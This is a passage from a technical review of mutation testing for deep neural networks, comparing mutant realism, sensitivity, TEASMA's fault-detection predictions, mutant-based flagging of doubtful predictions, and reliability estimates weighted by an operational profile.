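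Testing on defect4ML is fairer than testing on the faults used for selection, but the collections share some faults, so the test is less independent than it looks. The method also removed every setting of the operator that changes the number of epochs, which had ranked among the best for coupling and overlap in the 86-fault study. A team that only wants realistic mutants might prefer to keep that operator.

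### Real faults and random damage

A tool's mutants can overlap with real faults just because they do about as much damage. Any damaged network, whether mutated or really faulty, is likely to fail first on the inputs that were already difficult for it. The 86-fault study did not control for this effect.

Ahmed and colleagues tested TensorMutation, which predicts how a training fault would have changed a network's weights. For each predicted change, they also made random changes of exactly the same size for comparison. They compared both kinds of change with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ on 12 programs with real faults. Two of the programs had such poor test sets that every method scored zero.

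| Method | Median overlap | TensorMutation better / worse | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 | – | – |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 | 8 / 2 | 0.322 |
| Random changes | 0.117 | 9 / 1 | 0.168 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 | 9 / 1 | 0.018 |

The p-values include a correction for making three comparisons. Only the advantage over DeepMutation++ is statistically significant.

Random changes reached about two-thirds of TensorMutation's median overlap and nearly matched DeepCrime's. Much of the mutants' apparent realism may therefore come from the size of the change. DeepCrime's advantage over DeepMutation++ in the 86-fault study may likewise partly reflect a better match in severity. The random changes did benefit somewhat from using sizes set by TensorMutation.

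The test covered so few programs that it could easily miss a real difference, so the result doesn't show that the direction of the change is irrelevant. One program also had a large influence. It was the only one where TensorMutation did worse than the random changes (0.143 against 0.347), and the difference was the largest in either direction. The real fault in that program caused only seven misclassifications in total across five networks. TensorMutation did better on all nine of the other programs where the two didn't tie.

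A difference in severity can limit overlap even when a mutant fails on exactly the right inputs. If a real fault has a total killing probability of 100 and a mutant has 10, their overlap cannot exceed 10/100 = 0.1. For one program with a badly chosen learning rate, DeepCrime's overlap was 0.008, the maximum possible, because the real fault was more than 100 times as damaging as the typical mutant. On the five programs from the other three collections with enough real failures to analyse, DeepCrime typically reached less than half of the maximum, so its mutants were also failing on the wrong inputs.

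DeepCrime's mutants are often mild by design, because the tool searches for faults that are hard to detect. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that published faults are unusually severe, since people are more likely to notice and report a fault with obvious effects. If so, comparing mutants with published faults makes the mild ones look unrealistic even if they resemble the faults that developers overlook, which a good test set most needs to catch.

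### Sensitivity to test-set quality

Mutants can also be useful without resembling real faults, as long as they distinguish strong test sets from weak ones. Humbatova and colleagues call this property sensitivity and used it to compare DeepCrime with DeepMutation++. Kim and colleagues define it as

sensitivity = (MS_strong − MS_weak) / MS_strong,

where MS is the mutation score. The strong test set is the original one. For classifiers, the weak set is the one described earlier, without the inputs on which the networks are least confident. If the strong set scores 0.8 and the weak set 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.75.

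Sensitivity and realism can conflict. A real fault that makes a classifier guess at random is easy to detect with either test set, so a mutant that reproduced it perfectly would have a sensitivity of 0.

Kim and colleagues measured the sensitivity of all three tools on four networks. These are averages over the operators that produced usable mutants:

| Network | DeepMutation++ | DeepCrime | MuFF |
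|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 20% | 85% | 100% |
| Speaker recognition | 7% | 47% | 92% |
| Eye direction | 1% | 26% | 29% |
| Steering | 40% | 50% | 89% |
| Average | 17% | 52% | 77% |

MuFF's average is 25 percentage points above DeepCrime's and 60 above DeepMutation++'s. Ahmed and colleagues describe MuFF as slightly less sensitive than DeepCrime, but in Kim and colleagues' own figures MuFF is more sensitive for all four networks.

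The size of MuFF's lead is less certain. DeepCrime's average for the steering network comes from only four operators, two with a sensitivity of 0% and two with 100%. Kim and colleagues also assign a sensitivity of 100% whenever the search finds usable mutants with the strong test set but not with the weak one. That makes sense if the weak set fails to kill stable mutants, but in some early trials of MuFF's weight inhibitor, the search with the weak set found no stable mutants, which is poor evidence that the set was weak.

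According to Ahmed and colleagues, DeepCrime's developers attributed its high sensitivity to basing its mutation operators on real faults and planting the faults before training. MuFF does neither. It shrinks some of a trained network's weights and searches for an amount that is barely detectable. Its results suggest that carefully controlling a mutation's strength is enough to make mutants sensitive, so high sensitivity isn't good evidence that mutants are realistic.

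Kim and colleagues also compared the patterns of neuron activity in the two tools' mutants and found that MuFF's mutants resembled each other more than they resembled DeepCrime's. Neither the 86-fault study nor the TensorMutation trial included MuFF, so it remains unknown how closely its mutants resemble real faults.

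## What a mutation score says about a test set

A network that labels 97% of its test images correctly may still have serious faults if the test set contains few of the images it gets wrong. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues designed TEASMA, which uses a test set's mutation score to predict what share of the network's faults the set will expose. A new test set doesn't need labels for this prediction, so a team can check whether it is good enough before paying people to label it.

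### Counting a network's faults

The number of wrong outputs is a poor measure of the number of faults. A network that misreads 200 smudged sevens probably has a single fault in how it handles smudged sevens. Unlike ordinary software, a trained network has no line of code to which a tester could trace the wrong outputs.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) estimate the number of faults by grouping similar mistakes. They describe each misclassified image with 512 numbers from an existing image network, VGG-16, plus the correct label and the wrong one. They compress these descriptions and run a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. They count each group as one fault and discard images that fit no group.

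TEASMA uses these groups to define a test set's fault detection rate:

FDR = (fault groups with at least one misclassified image in the test set) / (all fault groups).

Suppose a network's mistakes fall into five groups. A test set with 12 misclassified images, all from one group, has a rate of 0.2, while a test set with four misclassified images, each from a different group, has a rate of 0.8.

To check whether the images in a group have a common problem, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two networks, once for each network's ten largest groups, adding 85% of the group's images to the training data each time. On average, the retrained networks correctly labelled 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The images in a group therefore do seem to have a common problem. Some of the improvement in other groups may have come from retraining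 alone, since the images were chosen because the original network had mislabelled them.

A fault group is very different from a mistake in training code. One bad learning rate could produce dozens of groups, and developers can't tell from a group what caused it. They can only try to fix it by retraining. A fault detection rate of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the test set would catch 90% of coding mistakes. *CAFD* (2026) still uses this grouping method, and *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) reports the number of groups alongside the number of mistakes.

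### How TEASMA makes a prediction

TEASMA builds a separate prediction model for each network:

1. The tester runs the network on its labelled training set and groups the mistakes.
2. The tester makes post-training mutants and draws random subsets of the training set, 300 of each size. For every subset, the tester calculates the mutation score and the fault detection rate. The sizes vary until the rates range from almost 0 to almost 1.
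3. The tester fits a curve that predicts the rate from the score. The candidates are a straight line, a quadratic curve, an exponential curve and a regression tree, which splits the scores into ranges and predicts the average rate in each. The one that fits best is kept.
4. The tester calculates the new test set's score on the same mutants and uses the curve to predict its rate, with a 95% prediction interval.

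If the predicted rate for a candidate test set is 0.7, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.78, a team that wants a rate of at least 0.9 needs more or different images.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried this on eight combinations of seven networks and six image sets, with 191 to 3,118 fault groups each. They drew random subsets from the official test sets and compared the predicted rates with the actual ones. They repeated this with three other measures in place of the mutation score. Two are forms of surprise coverage, which measures how evenly the test images spread over a range from familiar to surprising, judged by the network's internal activity. The third, input distribution coverage, uses a separate network instead of the one under test to extract features from the images, and counts how many combinations of features the test set covers.

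| Measure | Lowest R² | Slope | Average error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.95–1.23 | 0.09 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 0.90 | 0.81–1.67 | 0.17 |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 1.10–1.62 | 0.18 |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | 0.79 | 1.48–8.32 | – |

R² measures how closely the actual rates follow a straight line when plotted against the predictions. A slope of 1 means the predictions are neither too high nor too low overall. The error is the root mean square error, so predictions from the mutation score were typically off by about 9 percentage points. Most slopes were above 1, so the method tended to underestimate the rate, which is the safer direction for a team deciding whether its test set is good enough.

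The prediction intervals are less reliable. The tester calculates them from the error on training subsets, which was between 0.01 and 0.05. The error on test subsets was larger for every network, ranging from 0.05 to 0.12. For the ImageNet network, it rose from 0.01 to 0.09. An interval based on an error of 0.01 would extend only about 0.02 in each direction, so it would often miss the actual rate.

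### Why the raw score is not enough

The curves differed greatly between networks. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of about 0.8 for a small network that classifies clothes, but only about 0.2 for a larger one that reads house numbers. The relationship was linear for only one of the eight combinations. For the others, the score initially rose faster than the fault detection rate, because the first mutants were easier to kill than the faults were to find.

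Abbasishahkoo and colleagues conclude that testers can't use the raw score to decide whether a test set is adequate, but tools still report it. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs many test-set measures through one interface, including mutation scores from both pre-training and post-training mutants. The program reports the standard mutation score and has no step that relates it to faults.

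### How much of the correlation comes from size

Larger test sets kill more mutants and also contain mistakes from more fault groups, so the two counts would rise together even if mutants were unrelated to faults.

Suppose a random image has a probability q of killing any given mutant and an unrelated probability p of exposing any given fault group. For a random set of n images, the expected mutation score S and fault detection rate F are

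S = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ and F = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Eliminating n gives

F = 1 − (1 − S)ᵏ, where k = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) ≈ p/q.

A tester could predict F very accurately from this smooth curve. If q is 0.007 and p is 0.001, a set of 230 images has an expected score of 0.80 and a rate of 0.21. If p and q are equal, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a rate of 0.80. These rates are close to the figures for the house-number and clothing networks, yet in this example the mutants provide no information about faults beyond what the size of the set provides.

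Two results suggest that the size of the test set matters a lot in practice. First, the average killing score, which doesn't grow with test set size, had a correlation below 0.1 with the fault detection rate for every network, whereas the class-based score used in TEASMA had a correlation of at least 0.98.

The second comes from Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who compared subsets of the same size. They drew 60 subsets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and found no significant correlation between surprise coverage and the number of fault groups. In the TEASMA trial, which mixed sizes, the same kind of measure had a correlation of 0.99 or more. Even the best measure in the fixed-size study, which scores how varied the images are, mostly had correlations around 0.3.

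Neither study tested mutation scores on subsets of equal size. The TEASMA trial didn't check how well the number of images alone would predict the fault detection rate, so it is unclear how much the mutants improve the prediction. Because the trial drew every test subset at random, it also doesn't show whether a mutation score can identify a large but badly chosen test set, which is the case where a team would most need a warning.

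The same question arises for ordinary software. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier study of human-written tests, in which the correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real bugs largely vanished after the researchers controlled for size. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen studied tests written by language models and found little evidence that size was responsible for the correlation. Researchers therefore need to check whether size explains the correlation in their own results.

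### What calibration on training data assumes

TEASMA learns the relationship between scores and faults from the training set, so its predictions depend on later inputs resembling the training data. Suppose a team trains a road-sign classifier only on summer photographs. The training mistakes can't include a group for signs covered in snow, so a test set of summer photographs could get a predicted rate of 0.95 and give the team no warning that the classifier fails in winter.

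The evaluation could not have revealed this problem either. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assigned each misclassified test image to the nearest group of training mistakes, so a new kind of mistake would count as an old one. They also left out fault groups that no image in the official test set could expose. A rate of 1 therefore means that a subset exposed every fault the full test set could, but the network may have others.

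They argue that if the data have changed enough to make a network inaccurate, the team should retrain it before worrying about the test set. That advice is sensible if the team already has labelled data from the new conditions, but a team with only summer photographs will measure high accuracy and see no reason to retrain.

The method also needs a network that makes enough mistakes on its training data. The networks in the trial had training accuracies from 89% to 97%, but some networks fit their training data much more closely. One house-number classifier in the study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues made only 151 mistakes on 73,257 training images, compared with 3,009 on 26,032 test images. Grouping the 151 mistakes would probably miss many of the network's problems.

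A tester has to repeat the calibration whenever the network changes. Calibration took about five times as long with mutation scores as with distance-based surprise coverage, and eight times as long as with input distribution coverage.

### Generating images to raise the score

If a test set misses some mutants, a team can look for images that kill them. *DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that does this with an evolutionary search. The tool starts from images the original network handles correctly and alters them slightly. For handwritten digits, it moves points on the outline, and for a network that estimates where an eye is looking, it changes settings in a program that draws eyes.

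DeepMetis's search favours images that bring several retrained copies of a mutant closer to a mistake, and images that differ from those it has already found. It keeps an image only if the original network gets it right and at least one copy of the mutant gets it wrong.

The standard test sets had mutation scores of 100% for digits and 92.5% for eyes, which left little room for improvement. Riccio and colleagues therefore weakened both sets, for instance by removing low-confidence digits, and selected 12 digit mutants and 10 eye mutants that the weakened sets failed to kill fully. The generated images raised the average score on these mutants from 2% to 89% for digits and from 29% to 68% for eyes, with an average of 19 new digits or 517 new eye images per mutant. DLFuzz, the tool that adds slight noise, reached 85% on the digits but needed 91 images.

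To imitate an unknown fault, the researchers left out one mutant at a time and added to the test set the images generated for mutants made with other operators. The enlarged test sets killed the missing mutant in 82% of runs. For the eye network, this meant adding more than 4,000 images to a set of 4,000. The researchers didn't add the same number of ordinary images for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from having more images. They used mutants as the unknown faults because they knew of no public collection of reproducible real faults. *TopoMap* (2025) also uses mutants in place of real faults when it tests whether groups of similar inputs reveal faulty networks.

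A mutation score can also rise without the test set exposing any more of a network's existing faults, as DeepMetis shows. DeepMetis keeps only images that the original network gets right, so adding them can't raise the fault detection rate as TEASMA defines it, which counts only groups of the original network's mistakes. The images could still be useful for checking later versions of the network, where a new mistake in the training code might have an effect similar to a mutant's. But a TEASMA curve built from random subsets would probably overestimate the fault detection rate of a test set enlarged with them.

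### A cheaper substitute for the score

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, propose replacing mutation scores with a measure that doesn't require mutants. It uses the list of numbers that a classifier computes just before its final probabilities. For each category, the tester averages these lists over the training images to find a centre. The dispersion of category i is the average distance of its test images from that centre:

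LSCD_i = (1/n_i) Σ dist(c_i, s_ij),

where c_i is the centre, s_ij is the list for the j-th test image whose true label is i, and n_i is the number of such images. The overall dispersion is the average over all the categories. A high value means that many test images are unlike the typical training examples of their category.

The tests of dispersion used digits, house numbers and German traffic signs, with 129 pre-training mutants. Dispersion had an average correlation of 0.87 with the mutation score, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. It was also about 37 times faster to calculate than surprise coverage.

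Vekariya and colleagues calculated the measures separately for each mutant and compared the results across mutants. Their mutation score is the share of images on which a mutant and the original network give different labels. The correlations therefore mainly show that mutants that disagree more with the original also place images further from the centres. They don't show that a test set with higher dispersion finds more faults, and the study didn't compare dispersion with real faults or fault groups.

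They also altered images with effects such as fog and blur and kept the ones the original network misclassified. On traffic signs, dispersion rose from 56 for the ordinary test set to almost 190 for these images. Some increase is expected, since a misclassified image usually lies far from the centre of its true category. Like the average killing score, dispersion falls when a tester adds easy images.

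Plain accuracy had an even stronger correlation with the mutation score, at −0.95. This correlation is almost automatic when the original network is right on nearly every image, because a mutant that disagrees with it is usually wrong. Accuracy is also simpler to calculate than dispersion, and both require labels.

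## Using mutants to judge a model's robustness and flag doubtful predictions

A mutation score describes a whole test set, but testers can also use mutants, which are slightly altered copies of a network, to examine single predictions. If the mutants label a photograph differently from the original network, the original label is fragile and may well be wrong. The check needs no human label, so a team can also run it on inputs that arrive after release.

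### Distance from the decision boundary

Suppose a classifier measures only the length of an animal's snout and labels anything over 5 cm a dog. Its decision boundary, the value at which the label changes, is 5 cm. A tester makes three mutants of the classifier, with boundaries at 4.6, 5.3 and 5.8 cm.

| Animal | Snout | Original label | Mutants' labels | Share that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
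| Collie | 10 cm | Dog | Dog, dog, dog | 0 |
| Terrier | 5.5 cm | Dog | Dog, dog, cat | 1/3 |
| Long-nosed cat | 5.1 cm | Dog (wrong) | Dog, cat, cat | 2/3 |
| Pug | 1 cm | Cat (wrong) | Cat, cat, cat | 0 |

Disagreement among the mutants reveals the mistake about the cat, which lies close to the boundary, but not the mistake about the pug, which lies far from the boundary on the wrong side. So a tester who looked only at disagreement would trust the pug's label as much as the collie's.

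### Detecting adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network mislabels it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, reasoned that attackers change an image as little as possible, so it usually ends up just past the boundary, and the mutants should therefore often disagree about its label. Their measure, the label change rate ς, is the same as the killing score of a single input.

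They tested one network that classifies digits and another that classifies everyday objects, using four post-training operators. They kept only mutants with at least 90% of the original's accuracy, the same cut-off as in DeepMutation++. The table shows average label change rates over 500 mutants made by applying neuron inversion to 5% of the digit network's neurons and 0.5% of the object network's.

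| Images | Digits | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Unaltered but mislabelled | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| Altered by one of five attacks | 28–59% | 22–48% |

The middle row is the most useful for ordinary testing. Even without an attacker, label change rates were six to eight times as high for images the networks got wrong as for images they got right.

Running hundreds of mutants on every image is slow, so Wang and colleagues use a sequential test, which decides after each mutant whether to stop. The tester sets a threshold ς_h and a small margin δ around it. After n mutants, of which z changed the label, the test calculates

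r = p₁ᶻ(1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᶻ / p₀ᶻ(1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᶻ, with p₁ = ς_h − δ and p₀ = ς_h + δ.

The ratio r is small if a high label change rate explains the results better, and large if a low rate does. With error limits of 5%, the test classifies the image as adversarial once r falls to 1/19 and as normal once r reaches 19.

For the digit network, the threshold was about 4.4%, slightly above the average for correctly labelled images, and δ was a tenth of the threshold. Each changed label then multiplies r by about 0.82, and each unchanged label by about 1.009. The test therefore needs 15 mutants to flag an image whose label changes every time, but 320 to clear one whose label never changes.

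With neuron inversion, the test detected on average 96.4% of adversarial digits and 90.6% of adversarial objects. These averages include ordinary mislabelled images, which Wang and colleagues also count as adversarial. The test raised false alarms on 10.3% of correctly labelled digits and 26% of correctly labelled objects. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more adversarial images.

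In everyday use, most alarms would be false. The object network mislabels 9.5% of its test images. If the test catches ordinary mistakes at the average rate, it would flag about 860 mistakes and 2,350 correct predictions among 10,000 images, so 27% of its alarms would point to real mistakes. For the more accurate digit network, the share would be about 14%.

None of the five attacks was designed to evade the test. An attacker who knew about it could push an image further past the boundary, where the mutants would agree on the wrong label. *Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges this weakness in its method, which also relies on distance from the boundary.

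Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, adapted the sequential test to models whose weights the tester can't see. They train a small stand-in network to imitate the model, mutate the stand-in, and select the adversarial images whose labels change most. They conclude that this ranks the model's mistakes better than other methods do, but their figures don't support that. Their method scored between 0.494 and 0.505 in all 24 trials, on a scale where a random order scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A few of the fault detection rates they report for other methods are above 1, which their formula rules out.

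### Aries and the accuracy of unlabelled data

Aries, a method by Hu and colleagues, estimates a network's accuracy on a new set of unlabelled images. It uses dropout instead of mutants. The tester runs each image through the network 50 times, switching off random neurons each time, so each run acts like a different mutant. Aries then groups the images by the share of runs that agree on the most common label.

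The main assumption is that a network is equally accurate on old and new images from the same group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled images and 1,000 new ones:

| Agreement between runs | Labelled images | Accuracy on them | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 700 | 99% | 600 |
| High | 200 | 80% | 300 |
| Low | 100 | 50% | 100 |

Applying each group's accuracy to the new images gives a first estimate of 0.6 × 99% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 88.4%. Aries makes a second estimate from the top group alone. The network's overall accuracy on the labelled images is 90.3%, and the share of images with complete agreement has dropped from 0.7 to 0.6, so the second estimate is 90.3% × 0.6/0.7 = 77.4%. Aries then averages the two estimates to get a final answer of 82.9%.

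Hu and colleagues tested Aries on four image classifiers and 13 kinds of altered images, such as brighter, blurred or foggy ones. The final estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.03 to 2.60 percentage points.

However, the main assumption failed on these images. Among the images on which all 50 runs agreed, one network labelled 99.57% of the originals correctly but only 95.10% of the brightened ones, so its error rate rose more than tenfold. As a result, the first estimate was too high in 48 of the 52 cases. The second was too low in 48 of the 52, because the altered images also included more that the network labelled correctly but with less agreement between runs.

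Aries therefore depends on two errors cancelling out. For the two larger networks, each estimate alone was off by more than 7 points on average, while the average of the two was off by less than 1. Hu and colleagues suggest why the errors have opposite signs, but not why they should be about the same size on other data. They also recommend 50 groups based on comparing several group counts on these same altered images. With 10 groups, the average error was 2.62 points instead of 0.61, so errors on new data will probably be larger than the published ones.

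When the researchers replaced dropout with post-training mutants, the average error rose:

| Network | Dropout | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (10 categories) | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| VGG16 (10 categories) | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| ResNet101 (200 categories) | 0.27 | 7.19 |
| DenseNet121 (200 categories) | 0.79 | 11.41 |

They suggest that dropout follows the learned boundary more closely because the network was trained with it, whereas random weight changes can move the boundary anywhere. Another possible reason is that mutants sort images into groups about as well as dropout does, but don't produce two errors that cancel. For ResNet101, the error with mutants is almost the same as the 7.09 points for the first dropout estimate alone, and the two errors are also close for ResNet20.

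### Choosing which inputs to label

A team with 10,000 unlabelled images and money to label only 500 would like to label the ones its network got wrong. PRIMA, a 2021 tool, looks for them by mutating both the images and the network. It prioritizes the images whose predictions vary most, using a ranking model that learns from labelled examples.

A simpler method is to start with the images on which the network is least confident. DeepGini scores each image as

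1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to category i. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of 0.185, while 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.655, so the second image comes first. This takes a single run of the network per image.

*ActGraph* (Chen, Ge and Zheng, 2022) compared the two methods while testing a third, new one. The scores below cover the first 100 images in each ranking, and a score of 1 means all the mistakes came first. The adversarial images come from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which can make a network very confident in a wrong label.

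| Network | PRIMA, unaltered | DeepGini, unaltered | PRIMA, adversarial | DeepGini, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.386 | 0.535 | 0.984 | 0.906 |
| VGG16 | 0.530 | 0.653 | 0.983 | 0.639 |
| ResNet18 | 0.415 | 0.586 | 0.989 | 0.559 |
| VGG19 | 0.886 | 0.828 | 0.948 | 0.430 |

On unaltered images, simple confidence did better than PRIMA for three of the four networks. PRIMA did far better on adversarial images, where confidence is misleading, but its ranking model had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the same attack. When it trained only on unaltered images and ranked a mixture of all kinds, its average score was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for DeepGini. Chen and colleagues also report that PRIMA took about 50 times as long as their own method, which doesn't use mutants.

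GraphPrior (2023) and NodeRank (2024) apply mutation-based ranking to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items, such as products that customers buy together. Both tools retrain altered versions of the network, record which ones classify each item differently from the original, and train a ranking model on that record.

In *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these tools with simpler methods and with their own, GraphRank, using four networks on each of three large datasets. The next table shows the average share of selected items that the network had misclassified, and the extra running time for one network on the largest dataset. Margin ranks items by the gap between the two highest probabilities.

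| Method | Based on | Real mistakes | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 25.9% | None |
| DeepGini | Confidence | 61.8% | Almost none |
| Margin | Confidence | 62.4% | Almost none |
| GraphPrior | Mutants | 64.1% | 91 minutes |
| NodeRank | Mutants | 66.1% | 97 minutes |
| GraphRank | Dropout, item data and links | 69.1% | 27 minutes |

NodeRank found about four more mistakes per 100 labelled items than margin did. That gain justifies an hour and a half of computing when labelling is slow, for example when an expert takes ten minutes per item.

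GraphRank outperforms the mutation tools because it splits its labelling budget into ten rounds and retrains its ranking model after each. Without these rounds, its average drops to 63.7%, below both GraphPrior and NodeRank. Yang and colleagues also limited the mutation tools to six mutants because of the computation retraining requires. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mutants are a worse signal than dropout.

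### D-Score

Researchers have also used mutants to score a whole network. *D-Score* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that examines how much an image classifier depends on an object's position.

The tester divides each convolutional layer, whose neurons are arranged like the image itself, into an n × n grid. Deleting the neurons in one square at a time shows how much accuracy the network loses without that part of the image. The tester then leaves the network intact, shrinks each test image and moves it towards one square at a time, and measures the accuracy again. The score combines the two sets of results:

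fitness = A − (1/n²)√Σ(fᵢ − gᵢ)²

robustness index = (1/n²)[√Σ(fᵢ − 1/n²)² + √Σ(gᵢ − 1/n²)² + √Σ(aᵢ − A)²]

D-Score = fitness − robustness index

Here A is the network's ordinary accuracy, and aᵢ is its accuracy when the images are moved towards square i. The numbers fᵢ are the accuracy losses from deleting each square, rescaled to add up to 1, and gᵢ are the accuracies aᵢ rescaled in the same way. Despite its name, a lower robustness index is better. These are the results for a 3 × 3 grid:

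| Network | Accuracy | Robustness index | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier A | 98.56% | 0.284 | 0.674 |
| Digit classifier B | 99.08% | 0.276 | 0.677 |
| Object classifier | 79.66% | 0.129 | 0.652 |

The object classifier is the most robust by the index but has the lowest D-Score, because its accuracy is much lower. A team that ranked networks by D-Score alone would miss how badly the digit classifiers handle digits away from the centre. Classifier A's accuracy fell from 94% with digits in the middle to 11% with digits in the bottom right corner.

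The index also penalises networks for features of the test set. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so deleting the central neurons lowers the accuracy of any digit classifier, even one that could read digits anywhere in the image. The accuracies aᵢ, which Zhang and colleagues list separately, measure tolerance to position more directly and don't require mutants.

### Stability under weight changes and under input changes

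In the snout example, raising the boundary by half a centimetre has the same effect as shortening every snout by half a centimetre, so a prediction unchanged by one is also unchanged by the other. This equivalence does not hold for networks in general, as two small classifiers show. Both output "dog" when their score is positive.

The first has the score 100x. At x = 0.02 the score is 2, and it stays positive even if a mutation halves the weight to 50. But a small change in the input, from 0.02 to −0.01, makes the score −1 and flips the label.

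The second has the score x₁ − 0.98x₂. If both inputs are 100, the score is again 2. Making both inputs 10% brighter raises it to 2.2, so the label stays the same. But changing the weight from 0.98 to 1.01 makes the score −1, so a small change in the weights flips the label even though the change in brightness did not.

Wang and colleagues compared how often mutants change an image's label with how often small random changes to the image do. Each figure below is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image has a higher label change rate than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The black-box attack works without access to the network's weights.

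| Mislabelled images | Mutants (neuron inversion) | Random image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, unaltered | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| Objects, unaltered | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| Objects, Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.926 | 0.839 |
| Objects, black-box attack | 0.874 | 0.925 |

The two kinds of change work equally well for ordinary mistakes, but which one works better for attacks depends on the attack. This supports PRIMA's approach of using both.

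A team has to test a network on images with fog or glare, because agreement between mutants on clear photographs doesn't show whether the network can handle those conditions. In the Aries trial, a network made far more mistakes on brightened images even when all 50 dropout runs agreed.

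## From test results to the failure rate in use

Suppose a team knows exactly how often its road-sign classifier fails in each kind of weather: on 1% of photographs in clear weather, 5% in rain and 40% in snow. The failure rate in use still depends on how often each kind of weather occurs. If 90% of the photographs show clear weather, 9% rain and 1% snow, the rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.75%.

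Other mixes give very different rates for the same classifier:

| Inputs | Clear | Rain | Snow | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.75% |
| Equal split | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| Snowier region | 80% | 10% | 10% | 5.3% |

The equal split comes from a script that makes one rainy and one snowy copy of every clear photograph. A tester who reported the overall result would overstate the failure rate almost ninefold. If the team sells the classifier in the snowier region, the failure rate there will be three times what the team expected.

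A raw violation rate is an even poorer estimate of the failure rate in use, because it includes false alarms and leaves out inputs on which the network makes the same mistake before and after the change. On the tested pairs, the average error rate is at least half the rate of genuine violations, but this minimum may not hold for other inputs.

In 2020, Guerriero concluded in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* that neither metamorphic nor mutation testing could assess reliability in its existing form. Guerriero gave the reason that both need labelled inputs, but metamorphic testing doesn't need them. The conclusion is still right, because neither method takes account of the operational profile.

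### Weighting small cells by the operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine robustness tests with an operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the failure rate on inputs from cell i and Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in that cell. This is the weather calculation with thousands of tiny categories instead of three.

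Their main example is a classifier that labels points on a square as red or green. It works like this:

1. They find the smallest distance between two labelled points of different colours, 0.004013, and make the cells slightly smaller, so that each cell should have only one correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. They smooth the collected points into a density, which gives the probability of each cell.
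3. They give each cell the label of the points in it. If a cell is empty, they use the label that the classifier most often gives to random points there. If it contains both colours, they count it as a certain failure.
4. They run the classifier on random points from each cell and record the share it gets wrong.

The last step resembles a metamorphic test that moves a labelled point slightly and requires the same label.

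Each cell's estimates have some uncertainty, which the researchers combine into a variance V for the whole failure rate. With 97.5% confidence, the rate is then at most

E + 1.96√V,

where E is the estimate of λ. They report an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%. Those figures don't fit the formula, which gives a bound of about 0.88%. The published bound is what results from leaving out the square root. Either the listed variance is really a standard deviation, or the bound is too low.

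The classifier's ordinary test error was 1.80%, more than three times the estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier being very robust. But they assume that their data represent the operational profile, which would make the test error a fair estimate of the failure rate. The empty cells may account for some of the difference. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its own predictions supply the wrong label, and the cell appears to have no failures.

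The method becomes impractical for images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range in half would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each digit to 8 numbers and each photograph of an object to 16. They divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for digits and 23,000 for objects. At the speeds they report, this takes about 20 hours for digits and 43 for objects. They estimated failure rates of 3.7% for digits and 23.4% for objects, compared with test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. Neither estimate has a confidence bound, because they left out the variance.

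A cautious tester could count every untested cell as a certain failure. If the tested cells cover 99% of the operational profile, the other 1% then adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, which is too much for a team that needs to show a rate below 0.1%.

### What a run of correct answers shows

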